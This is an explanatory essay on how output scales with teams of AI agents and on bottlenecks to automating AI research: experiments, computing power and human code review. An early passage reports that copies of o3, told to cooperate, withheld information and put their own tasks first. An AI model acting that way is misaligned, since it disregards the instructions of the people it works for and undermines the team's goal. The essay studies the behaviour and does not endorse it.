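Copies of the same model may fail to help one another even when communication is free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with teams of ten agents, all running the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information spread around the team. Agents could see who held each piece, ask for it, and send pieces to others, all for free. Their instructions were to cooperate and maximise the team's revenue.

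A simple script finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as possible. Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 161. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 finished 34, compared with 103 for ten copies of the weaker o3-mini.

Yadav and colleagues then let software do part of the work. When the software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95% of the script's score, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the software made the requests and the copies answered them, o3 reached only 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, bargaining or putting its own tasks first. It had nothing to gain from this, since sending information had no downside for the sender. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared almost tripled o3's output. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini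 doubled its output when the instructions spelled out what to do.

The experiment also gives the clearest measurement of what happens when a team doubles in size:

| Team | Tasks finished by 10 agents | Tasks finished by 20 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 204 | 400 | 1.96 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.82 times |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.54 times |
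| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.13 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 0.97 times |

The script's output almost doubled, so this kind of work can be divided among 20 agents with hardly any loss. Gemini came fairly close, with 1.82 times the output. If every further doubling of the team had the same effect, a team a hundred times larger would finish about 53 times as many tasks. At Claude Sonnet 4's rate, it would finish only about 18 times as many. Nobody has tested whether either rate continues, and o3's increase starts from such a low score that it is weak evidence of how much a competent team would gain from more agents.

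Yadav and colleagues also report that Gemini's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% when the team doubled, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while the second equals the number of finished tasks divided by 400. Measured against the script both times, Gemini's efficiency fell only from 79% to 73%.

These results are about the number of tasks finished, and the tasks were easy once an agent had the information. A team working on a hard problem would also have to decide which information matters.

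### Compilers, browsers and the division of labour

Companies have also used large teams of agents on real software. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, a lead agent directs others to search in parallel. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the increase comes from searching rather than coordination, but a customer would still need a considerably better answer to justify the expense.

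In a larger project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into processor instructions. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. That averages about $10 and 50 lines per session.

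In a review on the website of the software company Modular, the compiler designer Chris Lattner compared the agents' compiler to a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The comparison also suggests why the work could be divided. Textbooks describe a compiler's standard parts and how they fit together, so the agents did not have to work out the division themselves.

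Cursor, which makes programming software, used far more agents. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked at once on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code using trillions of tokens, or roughly a million per line. A line of code contains perhaps ten tokens, so nearly all the tokens must have gone on reading, planning, testing and discarded work.

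Cursor's first method, in which agents organised themselves through shared files, failed. It led to bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risks, according to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of Lin's post. A shared file easily becomes a bottleneck if only one agent can update it at a time. Suppose each agent works for nine minutes and then needs the file for one minute to record its progress and choose another task. Ten agents can take turns without waiting, but an eleventh would have to wait, and a hundred would finish no more work than ten. This is Amdahl's limit again, with the shared file as the serial part of the job.

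Cursor then gave its agents different roles. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners and sub-planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Workers could focus on their own tasks without following the whole project. Planners could hand parts of the plan to sub-planners, so no single agent had to deal with hundreds of others.

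This system produced a web browser called FastRender. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, refers to thousands of agents working on it in parallel. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, which summarises a later post by Cursor, says that the task had overwhelmed a single agent. The first systems with separate roles still had trouble keeping agents synchronised and sharing computing resources, so Cursor added more levels of planning. Better organisation was probably not the only reason for the improvement, since Cursor told Fortune (2026) that newer models stay coherent for much longer than earlier ones.

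These projects show that large teams of agents can produce working software, but not how output grows with team size. Measuring that would require a test like the one Trammell proposes, with teams of different sizes building the same compiler. Counting lines of code would not be enough, because a badly coordinated team may write the same function several times.

### Do copies coordinate more easily than people?

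Copies start with the same knowledge and memories, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. If an agent already knows a late project, adding copies of it would avoid one of the main delays Brooks described, because nobody would have to train the newcomers.

Copies share only what they knew when they separated. If each of one hundred copies then writes a page of notes every hour, a copy that wants to keep up has to read 99 pages an hour. Copies may read much faster than people, but the total amount of reading still grows with the square of the team's size. To avoid this, they would need either a shared memory that gives each copy only what it needs, or an organisation in which most copies can ignore one another.

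Copies of a model share the same weights, or learned settings, but this does not guarantee that they will cooperate. Copies of o3 have withheld information from one another. Each one seems to have put its own tasks ahead of the team's, despite its instructions.

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of shared weights when they tried 13 teams that mixed different models on the web-search tasks. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, but without one they scored 2 points higher. The lower score may reflect the weaker models in the mixed teams, while the higher score shows that agents can work together without identical weights. A fairer test would compare copies of one model with a mixture of equally able models.

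These experiments also made little use of the main advantage copies have. Li and colleagues gave each copy a different personality, and Yadav and colleagues divided the information among the agents. Neither experiment let one agent study a problem for a week and then split into a hundred copies that all remembered that week. The agents also didn't exchange their internal states directly, which Kim and colleagues suggest might change how overhead grows with team size.

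### Which limits would remain

Several of the losses are due to the particular models that researchers tested. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and most of the other controlled experiments used models from 2025. In the experiment on sharing information, the script's near-doubling shows that Claude Sonnet 4's lower figure was due to the model, not the task. Better training, clearer instructions or a small reward might remove most of that shortfall.

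Other losses come from a team's design. A group in which everyone rereads everything will end up spending much of its effort on reading, however good its members are, but one hundred copies don't have to work that way. Cursor's switch from shared files to planners is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology.

Some limits apply to any team, however it is organised. A worker cannot craft an object until someone has brought the materials. A coordinator can read only so much in an hour, and adding levels of coordinators makes news take longer to travel between workers. When agents change connected parts of a program at the same time, somebody has to check that the changes work together. Faster copies would reduce all of these delays, but adding more copies at the same speed would not.

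A team also has to know how to divide its work. Textbooks already described how to divide a compiler into parts, and the financial questions had obvious parts. In research, people often discover how a problem divides only after they have solved much of it. If one hundred copies start too early, they may split the problem in the wrong places and have to discard much of their work. It may be better to have one or a few copies work on the problem until its parts are clear, and then add the rest.

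## Experiments, computing time and human checking as limits

Suppose a battery chemist wants to know whether a new cell still holds its charge after a thousand cycles. If each cycle takes two hours, the test takes twelve weeks. One hundred copies of the chemist would also wait twelve weeks for the result. A single copy thinking one hundred times faster would wait just as long, and the wait would seem to it like 23 years.

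Some people conclude that once a field has plenty of thinking, neither copies nor speed will help much, because progress would then depend on test results, computing time and the approval of people who check the work. This argument applies to a field's rate of progress and to hard problems that only an experiment can settle. It matters less for completing tasks such as translating manuals, though someone may still have to check the translations.

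### Telescopes and proofs

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* contrasts astronomy with mathematics. Astronomers compete for time on expensive telescopes, so Yudkowsky expects that if they all thought twice as fast, they would only become more frustrated with the wait. Theoretical mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. If instruments were the main limit on other sciences, one might expect mathematics to be far more advanced than they are. Yudkowsky raises this possibility, citing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of mathematical depth, but leaves the question open.

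Most fields are limited partly by their instruments and partly by their researchers' thinking, and Yudkowsky suggests judging which matters more by how fully the instruments are used. Observatories and particle accelerators schedule every minute of the day, but most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. A laboratory that leaves its instruments idle for half the day can't be short of them, so he infers that the researchers' thinking limits most fields.

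The empty laboratory shows which resource is scarce today, but not how much faster the work could go. A laboratory open 40 hours a week uses its instruments less than a quarter of the time, so researchers who never slept could use them 4.2 times as much. To go faster still, they would need more instruments or would have to learn more from each hour of use. The example also doesn't favour speeding up a mind over copying it, because a night shift would keep the instruments running just as well.

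If instruments became the limit, laboratories would have more reason to invest in better ones. Yudkowsky points out that there has been little demand for very fast equipment while its users were slow. An AI researcher interviewed by Forethought similarly suggested that the best use of abundant thinking might be to design physical laboratories that return results quickly.

But building an instrument takes longer than rewriting a program, so the wait could still prevent a very rapid acceleration. Yudkowsky replies that a fast enough mind could get much more out of existing data. He compares it to a civilisation locked in a box, drawing every possible inference from each observation and looking for the quickest way to affect the world outside.

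Some waits would remain even then. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports two examples from Anthropic: no AI can learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election earlier than a constitution allows. Ordinary research involves shorter waits of the same kind. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes a project that uses confidential US government records. The researchers need approval from the Census Bureau, access to a secure data centre and, at the end, a disclosure process. Thinking faster would help them write the proposal but would not shorten their wait for officials.

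### How far thinking can replace experiments

Careful planning can replace some experiments. A chemist who thinks for longer may notice that two tests would give the same information, or that a third is bound to fail, and leave them out. The elasticity of substitution measures how far this can go. For two inputs that start with equal weight, the usual formula is:

output = (½ · T^r + ½ · E^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

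T is the amount of thinking and E is the number of experiments, each relative to its starting level, and σ is the elasticity. Equal weight means that, at the start, 1% more of either input raises output by about half a percent. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × E.

Suppose thinking rises 100-fold and experiments stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2 times its old level. If the elasticity is 1, output rises to 10 times its old level.

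| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the thinking | Output with a million times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Below 1, there is a ceiling that no amount of thinking can break through, and the laboratory in the second row has almost reached it with its first hundredfold increase. The starting weights matter too. If thinking began with 90% of the weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10 instead of 2. (At that elasticity the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with the weight of thinking in place of the share of work that divides.)

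A low elasticity also makes the choice between speed and copies less important. With a parallel exponent λ of 0.6, one hundred times as many researchers do only 16 times as much effective thinking, while researchers who think one hundred times faster do one hundred times as much. At an elasticity of 1, the copies multiply output by 4 and the speedup multiplies it by 10. At 0.5, the copies multiply it by 1.9 and the speedup multiplies it by 2.

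These figures are for a fixed number of experiments, but a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it elsewhere. Jones allows for this in a model where a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks for machines and tasks for people, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them. Suppose machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people, and then become one hundred times as cost-effective. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress would become 3.3 times as fast, because the laboratory could move money to the tasks that people still do. However cost-effective the machines became, progress couldn't be more than four times as fast unless they took over more tasks.

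Jones also gives a rule for small improvements. The immediate gain in the rate of progress equals the improvement in the machines multiplied by their share of research spending. In the example, machines start with half the spending, so making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 5%. After the hundredfold improvement, their share has fallen to 9%, so another 10% improvement adds less than 1%.

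### Five researchers and a 900-fold workforce

Most experiments in AI research are computations. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train models with it, and the largest models take months to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only about 10%.

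In Forethought's interviews of March 2024, about a company with 30 copies of each employee at 30 times human speed, the copies had their own hardware. They took none away from the experiments, and the company's supply of computing power kept growing at its recent rate. Forethought first asked each of the five researchers about a large project they had worked on, then about AI progress as a whole. Dividing the normal time by each researcher's estimate gives the following speed-ups:

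| Researcher | One large project | 3 to 5 years of AI progress | 10 years of progress | 30 to 60 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2 to 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | | |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | | | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times | |
| 5 | | 3 times | 5 to 10 times | |

All of these are a small fraction of 900. If thinking and experiments start with equal weight and none of the extra thinking is wasted, a twofold speed-up implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and a twentyfold speed-up implies about 0.93. The researchers disagree about whether the advantage grows or shrinks with time. The first and fifth put it higher over ten years than over three, but the fourth puts it much lower.

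One researcher said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so more ideas would mostly make the queue longer. The five researchers disagreed widely about how much better the copies could use the hardware. Researcher 3 guessed that avoiding all bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project by a factor of two to five, better design by a factor of two to four, and running experiments at the smallest useful scale by a factor of ten. If these gains multiply, the experimental part would go 40 to 200 times as fast. Researcher 1's guesses for the same three improvements multiply to a speedup of less than 1.6 times.

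Copies could help most with small experiments, where the time it takes to write the code is usually a tighter limit than the hardware. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helps large language models but might have done nothing for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A company that tested the method only on models of that size could have wrongly abandoned it.

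Forethought found its interviewees through personal contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The estimates are also guesses about a hypothetical company, made before AI agents did much real research. They are useful mainly for showing where experienced researchers expect delays.

### What the companies' spending shows

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025 from the decisions of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data run from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's cover the whole period. They reasoned that if computing gets cheaper while salaries don't, and the companies respond by buying far more computing for each researcher, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other.

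The price per calculation did fall a lot, and the companies bought much more computing per researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. With that value, the formula above gives about 35 times the output for 100 times the thinking.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments differently, dividing each company's research computing by the amount it used to train its models. They did this because an experiment close to the size of the best models needs more computing as those models grow. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive compared with salaries, yet the companies hadn't replaced them with more researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, at which extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

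So data from the same companies and years suggest either a 35-fold gain or none, depending on whether a researcher needs a fixed amount of computing or a fixed number of near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version, but their data were seriously limited. They knew the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed, which is what they needed to measure. They also treated all researchers as alike, so neither estimate shows how much faster or better researchers would contribute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven other economists, calls the results inconclusive.

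It suggests several ways to get better evidence. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

The managers would have to answer very precisely. With equal weights, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.5 if researchers and computing are perfect substitutes. Hardly anyone could judge from experience which figure is right. With 100 times the researchers, the figures become about 2, 10 and 50. A company can't hire that many people for a test, but it could run one agent and then a hundred with the same total allowance for experiments.

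### The slow-company reply

Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison of three companies, described earlier for what it implies about speed, was mainly a reply to the claim that computing power would be the bottleneck. SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp all have the same total amount of computing, 10 million chip-years, but very different amounts for each researcher. The post measures it in Nvidia's H100 chips:

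| Company | Researchers | Working time, as the researchers experience it | Chips per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | 625,000 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | 2,500 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | 1 |

If computing were all that mattered, SlowCorp would do about as well as NormalCorp. Almost nobody expects that, so thinking must matter too. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* then challenges the idea that more thinking would stop helping at exactly the amount NormalCorp has. If it doesn't stop there, AutomatedCorp should gain a great deal from its extra thinking, and the post uses this reasoning to estimate a speed-up of about 20 times.

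The elasticity formula shows how someone could accept the first step and reject the second. NormalCorp does 250 times as much thinking as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights for NormalCorp, SlowCorp would achieve less than 1% of what NormalCorp does, but AutomatedCorp would achieve only twice as much as NormalCorp. At an elasticity of 1, SlowCorp would achieve 6% as much as NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times as much. Both elasticities fit a strong feeling that SlowCorp would do terribly, so we can't use that feeling to choose between them.

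The post illustrates this objection with a wheat field. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times the water would hardly improve it. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is similar, since the computing power behind it grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and kept being useful. It would be quite a coincidence if people had just reached the point where more thinking stops helping. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also argue that thinking faster wouldn't help them, and they would be wrong if our extra speed has been useful.

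A commenter under the post argued, in line with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may hardly have changed, because models grew along with computing power. If so, the past twelve years don't show what happens when thinking grows much faster than experiments. One reply was that a company could choose to train smaller models, which would allow many more experiments near that size. It might have to use a thousand times less training computation, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. That could be worthwhile if the copies made progress many times faster. But another commenter doubted that researchers could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting with models as small as GPT-2.

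Another commenter objected that nobody at SlowCorp would know what to do with 625,000 chips each, because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If AI research had always had few people and huge amounts of hardware, its researchers would probably have automated much more of their work, and they would do much better than SlowCorp. The commenter thought this imaginary field was the relevant comparison, but found it too hard to picture to have any intuition about it. A third commenter accepted the comparison but thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one, because large groups are hard to manage.

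### Human checking

People also have to check what the copies produce. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing a change and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it. If copies write the change instantly, it is ready in one hour instead of five. One hundred copies can write hundreds of changes an hour, but the colleague can still review only one an hour.

Anthropic says human code review has become its new bottleneck, The Decoder reports. The company also describes a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while still setting the direction. Each of them would then be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 people, and could check very little of it.

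The available figures for 2026 depend a good deal on what people count, and most come from the companies or workers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of them:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many | Anthropic, about itself |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
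| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers, in a METR survey |
| Effect on the firm over the past three years | None, according to nine in ten | More than 5,000 executives, in a survey |

The first two rows may differ because AI has sped up writing code more than the rest of the job, though AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. The last row covers ordinary firms, many of which may use AI very little. None of these figures measures how fast AI research progresses. Self-reports can also be badly wrong, and a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI made them less productive.

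A company could remove the queue by letting copies do the reviewing, but a reviewer that is a copy of the writer may overlook the same mistakes. Automatic tests are safer where they exist. The economists therefore expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to verify, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

Improving only the easy part of a process soon stops helping much. If training consisted of two procedures that used equal resources, and AI made one of them a hundred times as efficient, then by Amdahl's law training as a whole would become only about twice as efficient. Hardware also sets a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip, however many copies of a mind work on improving the program.

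### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

If better models speed up research enough, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens when:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term compares the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth of research effort. The economists assume that both triple every year, which makes the term 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The third term is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The pace will fall unless those points double the effective amount of research, which requires roughly 15% more research effort for each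 point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and the economists think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs computing power too.

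The threshold is also uncertain. In one of the estimates they list, AI software becomes ten times as efficient every year instead of three times. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, which the fourfold figure would exceed but the twofold figure would not. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

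That figure also shows that copies compete with experiments, because a company with a fixed number of chips can use each one to run either a copy or an experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run its researchers. OpenAI may have found the extra thinking worth the experiments it gave up, but it didn't say how large the share was at the start, so the share could still be small after growing a hundredfold.

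The effect of each point is probably rising. Anthropic published a comparison of people's and Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If choosing experiments well is how thinking replaces computing power, this result is more relevant than the number of lines of code, though it is again a company's test of its own model.

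*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more repetition and loss as companies add agents and computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a different conclusion by including the rest of the economy. Higher output pays for more research, and automation in one field helps others. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, because those tasks are then no longer limited by how fast people work.

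In a research note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Much of the missing evidence is in AI companies' financial accounts. No public data show how they divide their research spending between running copies and running experiments, or how that division has changed as the copies improved.
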